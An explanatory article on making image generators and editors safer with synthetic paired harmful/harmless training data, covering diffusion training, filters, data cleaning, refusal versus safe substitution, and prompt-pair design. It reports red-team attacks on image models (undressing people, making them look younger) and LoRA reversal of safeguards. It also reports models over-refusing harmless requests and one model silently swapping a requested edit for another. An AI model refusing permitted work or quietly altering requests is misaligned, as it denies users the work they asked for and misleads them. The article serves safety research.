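# Synthetic paired training data for making image generators and editors safer

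## How image generators and editors learn, and why safety training needs pairs

Text-to-image generators make an image from a written prompt alone. Instruction-based image editors take an image and a written instruction, such as "make it snow", and return a changed image. Both can produce material that their developers do not want, including sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, depictions of child abuse, gore and hateful propaganda. Developers can respond by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples chosen for the purpose. Sometimes these examples come in matched pairs, each containing a harmful and a harmless example that differ, as far as possible, only in what makes one of them harmful. The harmless example, called the safe counterpart, keeps the scene, subject and style of the harmful one. Such pairs are rare among ordinary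 photographs, so researchers make them synthetically, using language models to write the prompts and image generators to draw the pictures.

The case for pairs rests on how these models learn in the first place, and on what the other safeguards leave undone.

### Learning to remove noise

Most image generators of recent years are diffusion models. Training takes a picture and its caption from a large collection and corrupts the picture with random noise, sometimes lightly, sometimes until almost nothing of it remains. A neural network receives the corrupted picture, the caption and a number for the amount of noise, and has to predict the noise. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field, give the usual formula for the corruption:

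zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the clean picture (in practice a compressed code for it, which saves computation), ε is the noise, and αₜ fixes how much of the picture survives at step t. With ε̂ for the network's prediction and c for the caption, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

This is a squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true noise at every position. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step, with the prompt influencing every prediction.

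This loss does not account for whether a picture should exist. The network learns as much from a violent photograph with an accurate caption as from a photograph of a teapot. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) says unsafe output arises because the model fits broad internet data, including the harmful parts, and may then produce explicit or violent pictures when asked, and occasionally even when not asked.

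Two variants matter for what follows. The first is flow matching, which Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) use for the editor described in *FLUX.1 Kontext*. It mixes picture and noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the difference between them, again with squared error. The second is the unified multimodal model, which reads and writes both text and images. One example is GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers its built-in image generation. Such models often produce a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces words. Because they can write text, they can also answer a request in words instead of drawing.

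### From generator to editor

An editor learns the same way as a generator, but with a source image as an extra input. Batifol and colleagues describe the aim as learning p(x | y, c), the probability of a result x given a source image y and an instruction c. Their editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, started as a trained text-to-image generator. They convert the source image into the same kind of numerical pieces as the image being generated and append them to that image's sequence. A constant offset in the source pieces' positions lets the network tell the two images apart. Training adds noise only to the result, and the loss still measures how well the network recovers it. If there is no source image, the extra pieces are left out and the same network works as a plain generator.

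Training of this kind needs triplets of a source picture, an instruction and a resulting picture, and few exist ready-made. InstructPix2Pix, which Tim Brooks, Aleksander Holynski and Alexei Efros published in 2022, generated its own. A GPT language model wrote the instructions, and the open generator Stable Diffusion produced the pictures before and after. Later datasets use more elaborate methods. To create examples of removing an object, according to Zang and colleagues, one model finds the object, another traces its outline, and a third fills the gap with plausible background. To teach addition, most datasets use the same process but swap the pictures, so that a picture with a cup removed becomes the source and the picture with the cup becomes the result. Automatic similarity scores are then used to discard triplets in which the change does not fit the instruction or the rest of the picture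 has shifted.

Editors trained on synthetic triplets inherit the weaknesses of the tools that made the triplets. Batifol and colleagues argue that this limits how varied and realistic the edits can be. The format is still convenient for safety work, because each triplet already contains two pictures of one scene that differ in one respect. Swapping the before and after images turns a triplet that adds a weapon into one that removes it.

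### Filters and erasure

The most common safeguards are filters that work outside the model and leave it unchanged. A prompt filter rejects unsafe requests before the model generates an image, and an output filter checks the finished image and withholds it if it is unsafe. A company that runs the model on its own servers can update both filters at any time, but once the weights are public, anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Filters also provide no alternative to the image they block, even when most of the request was harmless.

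Concept erasure fine-tunes a generator's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. A common method trains the network to move its prediction for the unwanted concept towards what it would have predicted with an empty prompt. This specifies what to remove from the picture but not what should replace it.

The remaining option is to remove the harmful pictures from the data before training. It is the earliest of the options and sounds the most thorough, because the model is never trained on those pictures.

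### How far clean training data goes

Until recently nobody had tested this under controlled conditions. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, did so by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image generator from scratch several times, with identical settings, on collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images. The collections held between 100,000 and about 8 million synthetic pictures, and LlavaGuard, a safety classifier for images, decided which of them counted as unsafe. Each finished model then answered 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial, meaning prompts meant to draw out unsafe pictures, and 1,000 harmless. These are the results for the four largest collections:

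| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Unsafe images in the training data make a model's outputs less safe, and a small amount causes most of the harm. The harm depends on the proportion of unsafe images. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when mixed in among 7.9 million pictures and 26.2% among one million. People making harmless requests would not notice the difference.

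The first row is the important one for fine-tuning. It shows that a model trained without any images the classifier had flagged still produced unsafe pictures in a sixth of the tests. To check whether the classifier had missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection with four classifiers and removed every picture that any of them flagged, 14.7% of the pool. The unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. A model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web did worse, at 23.1%, so the synthetic training pictures were not to blame. A model trained on just 769,000 synthetic pictures, filtered in the same way, had a rate of 15.3%, so the smaller size of the web collection does not explain the gap either.

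Changing the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers, helped most. SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe meanings, brought the rate down to 9.6% when combined with filtered data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the remaining unsafe images come from composition, meaning that a network that has seen bodies, knives and red liquid in harmless pictures can combine them into a harmful one. Their evidence is indirect. They looked for a single "unsafe" direction in the encoder's output and removed it, but the rate did not fall, which leaves the image network as the most likely source.

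The evidence that a floor exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact height. Five training runs of the 0% model had average unsafe rates between 14.5% and 19.3%, so the drop from 16.6% to 13.6% is smaller than the variation between runs. The choice of classifier matters even more. Four classifiers put the same model's unsafe rate between 9.2% and 19.3%, although they agreed on the order of the models. Nine in ten prompts were adversarial, so the rates are also a poor guide to everyday use. The experiment covers only text-to-image generators. An editor also receives a picture from the user, which can contain content that cleaning the training data could not have removed.

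Two other findings affect what fine-tuning has to do. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts sixteen times each on the 0% model, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did, and only 2% always did, so there is no short list of bad prompts to block. Cleaning the data worked best against nudity and sexual content, which a model needs to have seen in order to draw. The rates for hate and self-harm showed no significant link to the amount of contamination, perhaps because a scene of humiliation can consist entirely of ordinary people and objects.

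### What a pair adds

Filtering removes examples from the training data but doesn't add any that pair a harmful request with the response the developer wants. A model trained on clean data therefore treats a harmful request like any other and tries to match the words. Fine-tuning can supply the missing pairs and can even keep the same squared error, changing only the target so that the model learns to recover a harmless image when the prompt asks for something harmful.

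When a network is trained to answer an unsafe prompt with a harmless picture, that picture should differ from the unsafe one only in the harmful content, just as a controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest constant. Take the prompt "a man lies bleeding on a station platform at night, film still". If the training set answers all such prompts with pleasant landscapes, the network can reduce its error by learning to leave out the blood, but also by learning that station platforms, night scenes or film stills call for landscapes, and nothing in the data corrects those mistakes. A safe counterpart would instead show the same platform at the same hour, with the man sitting unhurt on a bench. Because the platform, the night and the style are still in the target, the network can't reduce its error by dropping them. Adding the harmless prompt that describes this second picture, with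 the same picture as its target, also trains the network to keep answering innocent requests for a man on a platform as before.

A similar argument applies to preference training, in which the model sees two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and learns to make the first more likely and the second less likely. These two effects largely cancel for features the pictures share, so the model mostly learns whatever differs between them. If the preferred picture is also brighter, or shows its subject from further away, the model learns some of that too.

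The demand is stricter for editors, because the source image determines most of the correct output and any needless change is easy to see. An image and an instruction can also be harmless separately but harmful together. For example, "put a rifle in his hands" is a reasonable instruction for a film poster but may be harmful when applied to a school portrait. An editor built purely as a diffusion model cannot decline in words, so its training example for such a request must still end in an image.

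The form of the loss suggests that training on closely matched pairs should remove harm with less damage to the model's other abilities than training on loosely matched pairs or on harmful examples alone, but experiments are needed to test this.

### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large generator takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a large weight matrix W. The layer then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a "rank" of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. Training normally starts with BA equal to zero, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. The result is a small file that a user can share, load or leave out. A LoRA that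 brings back unwanted content is just as small and easy to share.

### Measures of harm and fidelity

Experiments on safety fine-tuning report how much harm remains and how much else has changed. Six measures recur:

| Measure | What it captures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of test prompts for which the model still produces the unwanted content | Lower |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | Distance between a set of generated images and a set of reference images, in the statistics of a vision network's features | Lower |
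| CLIP score | Match between an image and a text, according to CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images | Higher |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Agreement of two images in brightness, contrast and local structure | Higher; 1 means identical |
| Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) | Distance between two images in the inner features of a vision network | Lower |
| DINO similarity | Closeness of two images in the features of DINO, a vision network that learned without labels | Higher |

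FID measures a whole set of images, so it can stay steady even when individual images lose their subject. In *No Safe Dose*, FID stayed between 26.3 and 28.1 for all seven main collections, and the CLIP score between 0.256 and 0.261, so Friedrich and colleagues conclude that filtering did not measurably reduce quality. SSIM, LPIPS and DINO similarity compare one image with another, which makes them suitable for checking whether an edit left the rest of the image alone. However, an editor that ignores every instruction and returns the source image gets a perfect score on all three.

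### What developers disclose

Companies that sell image models train them for safety but publish very little about the examples they use. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safeguards are filtered training data, refusals before a request reaches the image model, and a monitoring model that checks both inputs and outputs. OpenAI reports that, on prompts designed to break its rules, an unsafe picture would have got past these safeguards in 1.09% of cases for one version of the model and 1.41% for the other. Much of this protection comes from blocking. In tests on sexual content, the system blocked 89.1% of cases for the more precise version, which drew a safe picture in 10.4%. OpenAI describes no safety fine-tuning of the image model itself. It released a successor, Images 2.6, which has its own system card, on 4 November 2026, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT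 Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback among the model's mitigations, but doesn't describe the data used for any of them.

Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX models, has disclosed the most, though it disclosed little at first. Batifol and colleagues' account of training FLUX.1 Kontext contains one sentence on safety, which mentions classifier-based filtering and adversarial training against child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. The model card for *FLUX.2-dev*, a later open-weight generator and editor, gives more detail. The company filtered the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to resist attacks through text and uploaded images, with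 outside testers probing it during the process. The training data for those rounds remains unknown. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open such releases are, found neither a list of data sources nor any training code.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports tests by Cinder, an outside firm, which ran nearly 4,000 prompts against the FLUX.2 models and their competitors. The prompts included requests to undress a person in a photograph, to make someone look younger, or to splice several people into one scene. Fine-tuning cut the number of successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can prevent much of the misuse that filtering the data cannot, for editors as well as generators, but it doesn't show which training examples were responsible. The tests also could not measure whether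 further fine-tuning or a LoRA would undo the effect. That question still matters because the company's newest open-weight editor, described in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), comes with a base version meant for fine-tuning.

Cinder's method is relevant to the design of training pairs because its human labelers recorded whether a model had avoided the forbidden content and, if so, how. For example, the model might have ignored the prompt, cropped the image, or obscured part of it. Black Forest Labs used these notes to refine its fine-tuning, but does not disclose which kind of response it wanted from the model.

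## Choosing what the model should do with a harmful request

A model fine-tuned on matched pairs learns whatever response the pairs contain, so developers have to choose that response before they write any prompts. Suppose a user asks for "two men fighting outside a bakery, morning light, watercolour" and the developer's policy rules out fights. Few policies are this strict, but the scene is mild enough to illustrate every option. The model could decline in words, return a black or blurred picture, or paint the same bakery in the same light with the two men talking. An editing model could return the user's picture unchanged. The model could also draw the fight, and a second model could then correct the picture.

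### Refusal in words

*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as a refusal only when the text says the request is impossible and the model produces no image. Its requests are impossible ones, such as drying out the third pond in a picture that has only one, but the definition works equally well for harmful requests. Under it, a model that writes an apology and then draws the fight has not refused. Some unified multimodal models have interfaces that produce an image whatever the text says, so training them to write refusals would not be enough.

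A pure diffusion editor cannot refuse in this sense, because it only outputs pictures. It could learn to paint the words "request declined", but the software around it would treat the result as a finished edit. Unified models also produce text. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs: some models generate text and image pieces in sequence, some refine both by diffusion, and some write text in sequence but draw by diffusion. In all three, the training example for a harmful request can be a sentence with no image.

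A developer also cannot tell an ordinary text-to-image generator to refuse. Language models accept a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, but *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that text-to-image generators treat all text as the user's. A filter outside the generator can still decline the request.

Refusal makes it clear to the user what happened and leaves no image to misuse. It also suits requests that would have nothing left if the harm were removed. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests requests for images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, even if they look innocent. A forged receipt contains nothing shocking, but the whole picture serves the fraud. A safe version would have to be useless as a receipt, so refusing is more honest than supplying one. The eleven generators in the test refused only 2.45% of such requests on average.

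The main drawback of a refusal is that it discards the harmless part of a request (the bakery) along with the harmful part (the fight). *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for over-refusal, also found that models that are better at rejecting harmful prompts tend to reject more harmless ones. How often this happens is hard to determine. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that the prompt filter GuardT2I let through only 27% of one set of harmless prompts and 52% of another. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured a false alarm rate of about 1% for the same filter on other prompts. Both results concern filters, and a model trained to refuse might reject harmless prompts at a different rate.

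A benchmark's scoring can also favour refusal. Lee and colleagues rate each response from 0 to 3, with 0 for a refusal and 1 for a harmless image. A model that answered every harmful request with a perfect harmless image would have a worse average risk rating than one that always refused, although both would have an attack success rate of zero.

### Blank, mosaic and unchanged images

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with an output filter that replaced flagged pictures with black ones. *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) built a similar response into the weights of the same generator. Its training data consisted of sets of three images: a nude image, the same image under a thick mosaic, and an everyday photograph of people. A neural network applied the mosaics, and 100 sets were enough.

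The mosaic let Li and colleagues train without text. Phrases that imply nudity are hard to list because they include performers' names and innocent-looking code words, whereas nude images resemble one another. They therefore used a blank prompt and changed only the self-attention layers, which relate parts of a picture to each other. One loss trained the network to turn noisy nude images into mosaics, and a second, with nine times the weight, preserved its ability to recover the everyday photographs.

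This worked very well for removing nudity. On a large set of prompts taken from captions of pornographic images, the original generator's pictures contained 4,533 exposed body parts, and the fine-tuned model's contained 27. On harmless captions, the CLIP score fell only slightly, from 24.56 to 24.33.

However, a user who triggers the mosaic gets a ruined picture, which Li and colleagues counted as a success. They treated a lower CLIP score on pornographic prompts as a sign of safety, and their model's score fell from 26.6 to 17.2. A model that kept the person, the room and the lighting but added clothes would probably have scored higher and so been rated less safe. The everyday photographs were also unrelated to the nude images, so the training data included no harmless versions of the same scenes.

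A text-to-image generator can be trained to suppress nudity without any target picture. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) fine-tuned only the text encoder, pushing its output for 30,000 unsafe prompts away from the original and holding its output for 30,000 safe prompts in place. The training didn't specify what an unsafe prompt should produce instead, yet the method removed about 99% of exposed body parts on each of four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts. The reason to use a target picture is to control what the user receives.

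An editing model can also be trained to return the source image unchanged. This takes little work, because the source serves as the target and the developer doesn't need to generate one. But users can't tell whether the model declined or failed, and if the source is itself harmful, the model returns a harmful image. Training on many such examples might also teach the model to ignore instructions in general. Shi and colleagues do not count an unchanged image as a refusal, since the model has still produced an image.

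### Safe transformation and repair

A safe transformation removes only the harmful part of a request. If the request is for a watercolour of a fight in a bakery, it keeps the bakery and the watercolour and removes the fight. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) call the target a "structure-preserving minimal counterfactual", the same scene with only the unwanted attribute removed or neutralised. A nude person becomes the same person clothed, an artist's style becomes a generic style with the same content, and an unwanted object is removed from the scene. They argue that erasing towards an empty prompt loses the layout of the picture and damages related concepts, so that removing "nudity" also harms "person".

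This response serves the user best when the harm is a small, separable part of the request. It also requires the most judgement from whoever makes the pairs, because the harmless version of a fight could be a conversation, a handshake or an empty street. The choice is easiest for nudity. Yuan and colleagues used one fixed prompt for a fully dressed person to guide all their sexual examples, but needed a language model to rewrite each violent, political or disturbing prompt separately.

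A safe image can still leave out much of what the user requested. When Zhang and colleagues tested PromptGuard on harmful prompts, it produced the highest share of safe images of any method they compared, but the CLIP score fell from 33.6 to 25.1. Removing the harmful part inevitably lowers the score somewhat, but Zhang and colleagues' own method lost only about one point while making nearly as many images safe. This suggests that PromptGuard also removed harmless parts of the request.

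Zhang and colleagues repair pictures after generation. A separate unified model receives the prompt and the finished picture, judges whether the picture is safe, and edits it if necessary. They argue that people can judge a picture only once they see it, and that a suspicious prompt often produces a harmless picture. Repair leaves those harmless pictures unchanged and works with any generator. But someone who runs the generator privately can easily leave out the repair step, just as they could an output filter.

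### The dispute over silent substitution

Most safe transformations happen without any explanation to the user. Yuan and colleagues present realistic safe images as more helpful than blocked or blurred ones, and for many users they surely are. Friedrich and colleagues found that generators occasionally produce unsafe images from harmless prompts. In those cases, the safe substitute is closer to what the user wanted than the original output.

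But when the user did ask for the fight, the model has changed the request without saying so. The best evidence on this comes from impossible requests. Shi and colleagues gave five unified models 1,050 impossible edits each and read the reasoning the models wrote before drawing. One model, SenseNova-U1.0, quietly replaced the task with a feasible one in 52.5% of its responses, usually by dropping the impossible part and editing an object that did exist. They treat this as a failure because a person or another program may trust a picture that only looks like a valid answer.

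The objection only partly applies to harmful requests. Someone who asked for a picture of a fight will usually notice if it doesn't show one. The change is easier to miss when the harmful element is a small detail, or when the picture goes straight into an automated process. Editing a real photograph is the worst case. If a journalist asks an image editor to brighten a photograph of a beating and gets back a bright photograph of a conversation, the journalist has a false record of the event. A refusal would be inconvenient but wouldn't mislead anyone.

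A unified model can return the safe picture with a sentence about what it left out, so it doesn't have to choose between the two. Its training examples would need to include such sentences. SafeEditor already produces written reasoning alongside each edited image. With a pure diffusion model, the surrounding application could show a notice, but it would first have to detect that the model had substituted a safe picture.

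### Why editing needs a finer rule

With a text-to-image generator, the prompt is the whole request, so a developer can label each prompt as harmful or harmless. An editing request also depends on the picture. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, separate the two parts of the request. They combine safe and unsafe images with neutral instructions (improve the quality, adjust the brightness, crop), risk-reducing ones (blur or obscure something sensitive) and harmful ones (add unsafe content or make it more prominent). Applied to the street scene, their scheme gives six cases:

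| Source image | Neutral instruction | Risk-reducing instruction | Harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: two men talk outside a bakery | "Brighten the picture": carry it out | "Blur the men's faces": carry it out | "Make one man punch the other": decline in words, or return the men still talking |
| Unsafe: the men fight, and one has a bleeding cut | "Brighten the picture": carry it out or decline, depending on the policy | "Blur the cut": carry it out | "Make the cut bigger": decline in words, or return the scene without the violence |

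A crude rule does the most obvious damage to requests in the risk-reducing column. Training an editor to reject every unsafe image also prevents people from making those images less harmful. In Yang and colleagues' tests, two commercial editors refused about a fifth of such requests. But no service should edit sexual images of children, even to blur them.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the right response to a request for a neutral edit of an unsafe image is debatable. The content already exists, so brightening it may create no new harm, but a sharper version of a hateful or sexual image is easier to spread. Their benchmark scores blocking as the better result, but they leave the decision to the platform's policy. A rule for each category of harm seems more sensible than one rule for all such edits, since a newspaper has good reason to brighten a violent photograph, but few people have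 good reason to enhance hateful propaganda. Under any policy, silently substituting safer content is a poor choice here because the user never asked for the content to change.

The table labels the image and the instruction separately, so it misses requests that are harmful only in combination, such as adding a rifle to a school portrait. Lee and colleagues built their editing tests from such requests. They started with the smallest element that breaks a policy, placed it in an ordinary scene, and divided the result between a picture and an instruction. For example, "Close his raised hand into a fist" is harmless if the man is cheering alone in the street, but threatening if he is leaning over someone. Developers therefore need to label the image and instruction together, based on the picture they would produce.

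### From response to training example

Once developers have settled on a response, they have to store it in a form that training can use. Six formats recur, and the street scene fits all of them:

| Format | The street scene in that format |
|---|---|
| Prompt pair | "Two men fighting outside a bakery, morning light, watercolour" and the same prompt with "talking" |
| Image pair | A watercolour of the fight and the same watercolour with the men talking |
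| Quadruplet | Both prompts and both pictures |
| Preference pair | The prompt for the fight, with the picture of the conversation preferred and the picture of the fight rejected |
| Requests matched on the same image | The picture of the men talking, once with "make them shake hands" (carry it out) and once with "make them punch each other" (decline) |
| Requests matched on the same instruction | "Close his raised hand into a fist", once with the man cheering alone (carry it out) and once with the man leaning over someone (decline) |

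A prompt pair does not specify how the two pictures should look, so it is mostly a starting point for the other formats. An image pair becomes an editing example when the developer adds an instruction such as "remove the violence", with the fight as the source and the conversation as the result.

The quadruplet holds the most information for a text-to-image generator. In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) draw two preference pairs from each one. The first pair uses the harmful prompt and prefers the safe picture to the harmful one. They note that training on the first pair alone could damage the generator, because it rewards pictures that do not follow the prompt. So they add a second pair with the same pictures and the same preference, but with the harmless prompt, which the safe picture does match.

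Pairs of closely matched requests suit models that must decide whether to act at all. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, each of 900 pairs has one picture and two different instructions. Each of the other 150 pairs has one instruction and two mazes that differ in a single cell, which blocks the only path in one maze. If impossible requests looked different from possible ones, a model could learn to refuse based on superficial cues.

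When a training pair uses the same image and changes only the instruction, a model can often identify the harmful request by reacting to a word like "punch" without using the image. Commercial editors already tend to rely on the instruction. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the two that refused over 80% of harmful instructions blocked fewer than a quarter of neutral edits to unsafe images. Pairs with the same instruction but different images remove this shortcut, because the model has to use the image to choose the right response.

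## Writing matched harmful and harmless prompts

For a text-to-image generator, each of these formats starts from two prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that should describe the same scene. Training requires thousands of pairs covering many kinds of harm, so developers have a language model write them, and the quality of the pairs depends on the instructions it is given. All the datasets below come from work on text-to-image generators, but only two of the five research teams used their pairs to fine-tune a generator.

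### From categories to captions

CoProV2, the dataset behind AlignGuard, shows the usual procedure. Liu and colleagues began with seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. They reused 723 concepts that a language model had named in these categories for an earlier dataset, CoPro. The concepts are keywords such as "blood", "knife", "riot" or "naked". The language model Mistral-Nemo then wrote harmful captions for each concept, ten at a time. Each caption was a single sentence of at most 15 words and had to contain the exact keyword. Finally, a language model rewrote every harmful caption as a harmless one, which produced 23,690 pairs, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

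CoProV2's main improvement over CoPro was in its harmful captions. To compare prompt sets, Liu and colleagues generated pictures from each and used two classifiers to find the share that were unsafe, a measure called the inappropriate probability. This share was 0.06 for ordinary photo captions and only 0.23 for CoPro, where the language model's captions often sounded grim but produced harmless pictures. CoProV2 reached 0.43, between the 0.36 and 0.47 of two sets of prompts written by people.

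The new instruction always required offensive, violent or sexual captions. If a keyword also had an innocent meaning, the model had to choose the offensive one. For "gun", the examples of good output included "A gun is positioned near a puddle of blood", and the examples of bad output included children playing with toy guns.

The higher rate matters because a generator learns little about harm from a pair unless the harmful prompt produces a harmful picture. If a prompt about a riot produces an orderly crowd, preference training still marks that picture as rejected, so the generator learns to avoid orderly crowds or whatever else separates the two pictures. To get 5,000 pairs with a picture that the classifiers flag, a developer would need about 21,700 pairs at CoPro's rate and about 11,600 at CoProV2's.

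Even with CoProV2, the classifiers classified more than half of the pictures as harmless, though they probably missed some harmful ones. The rate also varies with the generator and the sample, and it reached 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the test prompts. Liu and colleagues report no training run on CoPro, so it is unknown how much the better captions improved the finished model.

### How much the rewrite should change

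The instruction Liu and colleagues used to generate harmless rewrites does not require a minimal change, although they describe the rewrite as one. Under it, the language model must turn the core idea into a "very positive statement", which may even be the opposite of the original, but need not keep the place, the people or the style. Given "two men fighting outside a bakery, morning light, watercolour", a model could comply with "friends celebrating in a sunny park". If the safe pictures are nearly all cheerful, a generator may learn to answer harmful prompts with cheerful scenes. In their published examples, the fine-tuned generator keeps much of the original layout, so many rewrites probably stayed closer to the original prompts than the instruction required.

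The keywords cause a subtler problem. Each harmful caption contains its keyword and the rewrite is supposed to drop it, so in the pairs for "knife", knives appear only on the harmful side, and nothing shows the generator that a knife in a kitchen is fine. The list of hate concepts even includes "leftist", an ordinary political label. Captions like the one about toy guns, which the instruction excludes, would have made useful harmless examples. Liu and colleagues recognise that a knife is safe in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment, but they dealt with this during training, using a separate LoRA for each category, rather than by changing the prompts.

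Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, set stricter rules for their method, SafeDIG:

1. Use the category label and the text to find the phrase that carries the risk.
2. If the harm sits in one phrase, replace that phrase using a template. Otherwise, rewrite the prompt conservatively, keeping the subject, scene, style, lighting, viewpoint and composition.
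3. Discard the pair if the safe prompt still contains unsafe content, introduces another category of harm, or changes the main harmless content.

Under these rules, "fighting" in the bakery prompt becomes "talking" and every other word stays.

SafeDIG uses activation steering, which alters the numbers passing through a network while it makes a picture, instead of fine-tuning the generator's weights. Xue and colleagues run both prompts through the generator and subtract the harmful prompt's activations from the safe one's to get a direction towards safety. Any other difference between the prompts also ends up in that direction, so steering needs closely matched prompts for much the same reason as fine-tuning does. Xue and colleagues concede that even their minimal rewrites do not isolate safety perfectly.

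Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) also wrote pairs for steering rather than fine-tuning, in a method called Conditioned Activation Transport. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write both prompts of a pair together instead of deriving one from the other. They divided six categories of harm into 23 subcategories. For each subcategory, Gemini proposed ten themes, such as a boxing match, and wrote ten pairs on each theme, for a total of 2,300. Its instructions included a good example, in which two boxers touch gloves before a fight in the harmless prompt and one lands a bloody punch in the harmful prompt, and a bad example, which paired a jogger in a park with a violent street fight. Working by theme gives the dataset a wide range of settings, including ordinary ones that a list of harmful keywords might not suggest.

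Prompts that share a theme can still describe very different scenes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues converted the prompts into vectors with a text-embedding model and set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 for each pair, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A person chewing sugar-free gum and a close-up of a rotting molar pass with 0.711, and a diagram of a home's plumbing and an overflowing toilet pass with 0.777. Pictures of the two prompts in each pair would have almost nothing in common. It is also unclear how much the filter removed, because the dataset has 2,300 pairs both before and after filtering, and one of the published samples scores 0.684, below the minimum.

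The harmful prompts have the same weakness as CoPro's. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran held-out harmful prompts through two generators without steering, a classifier flagged only 34% of the images from one and 32% from the other.

Another rule is to change the harmful action or its target and keep the people, objects and setting the same as far as possible. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) write their pairs this way in *From Concepts to Interactions* because, they argue, harm often lies in who does what to whom. Erasing "knife" from a generator instead can leave it drawing cooks who cut vegetables with their bare hands. In one example pair, a man and a woman stand beside a kitchen counter with a loaf of bread on it. In the harmful prompt he stabs the woman with a knife, and in the safe prompt he slices the bread with it.

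The loaf plays no part in the stabbing, but it gives the man something else to cut, so the safe prompt can keep every person and object. A rewriter that receives a finished harmful prompt has no object included for this purpose, so matching a pair is easier when the writer plans both prompts from the start. Gong and colleagues exclude pairs in which they cannot reliably identify the harmful interaction.

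They also freeze the generator's weights and train an added module that weakens harmful relations as the image forms. On one set of violent prompts, the attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 34.8%. However, their experiments varied the module's design, not the pairs. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their pairing rules against looser ones, so none of these results provide much evidence about which rule works best.

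### Offensive words inside pictures

In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (AAAI 2026), Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues wrote prompts that differ in a single word and used them for fine-tuning. Recent generators can draw legible text on signs, posters and clothing, including slurs and sexual insults. A filter that reads the text in a finished picture and checks it for offensive words caught only 91% of cases for the generator FLUX and 50% for SDXL. Small spelling mistakes make the filter miss words that people still recognise. AURA, a method that dampens the neurons behind toxic output in language models, garbled harmless words almost as much as offensive ones.

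Kumar and colleagues collected 437 offensive words and had GPT-4 suggest a harmless alternative with a related meaning for each. They inserted the words into 218 templates, such as a little panda holding a sign. They used 337 of the word pairs for training and 100 for testing, which gave 73,466 training pairs and 21,800 test pairs.

To make the pictures match, they first generated the offensive one and stored the network's intermediate activations, then reused those activations while generating the other from the harmless prompt. The two pictures were nearly identical except for the word.

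During training, the network receives the offensive prompt c and a noisy version zₜ of the offensive picture, and estimates the clean picture, x̂. The loss compares this estimate with the harmless picture:

‖w(t) · (x̂(zₜ, t, c) − x_harmless)‖²

The weight w(t) emphasises the middle and later steps of generation, when the letters become clear. Kumar and colleagues applied LoRA only to the few attention layers that earlier research had linked to drawing text. To measure the effect, they used software to read the text in each picture and counted the single-character edits separating the requested word from the closest match. A higher count means a less recognisable word:

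| Generator | Harmless words, before → after | Offensive words, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.27 → 4.34 | 1.84 → 5.47 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1.67 → 5.45 | 1.85 → 6.57 |
| SDXL | 2.35 → 7.10 | 2.11 → 7.80 |

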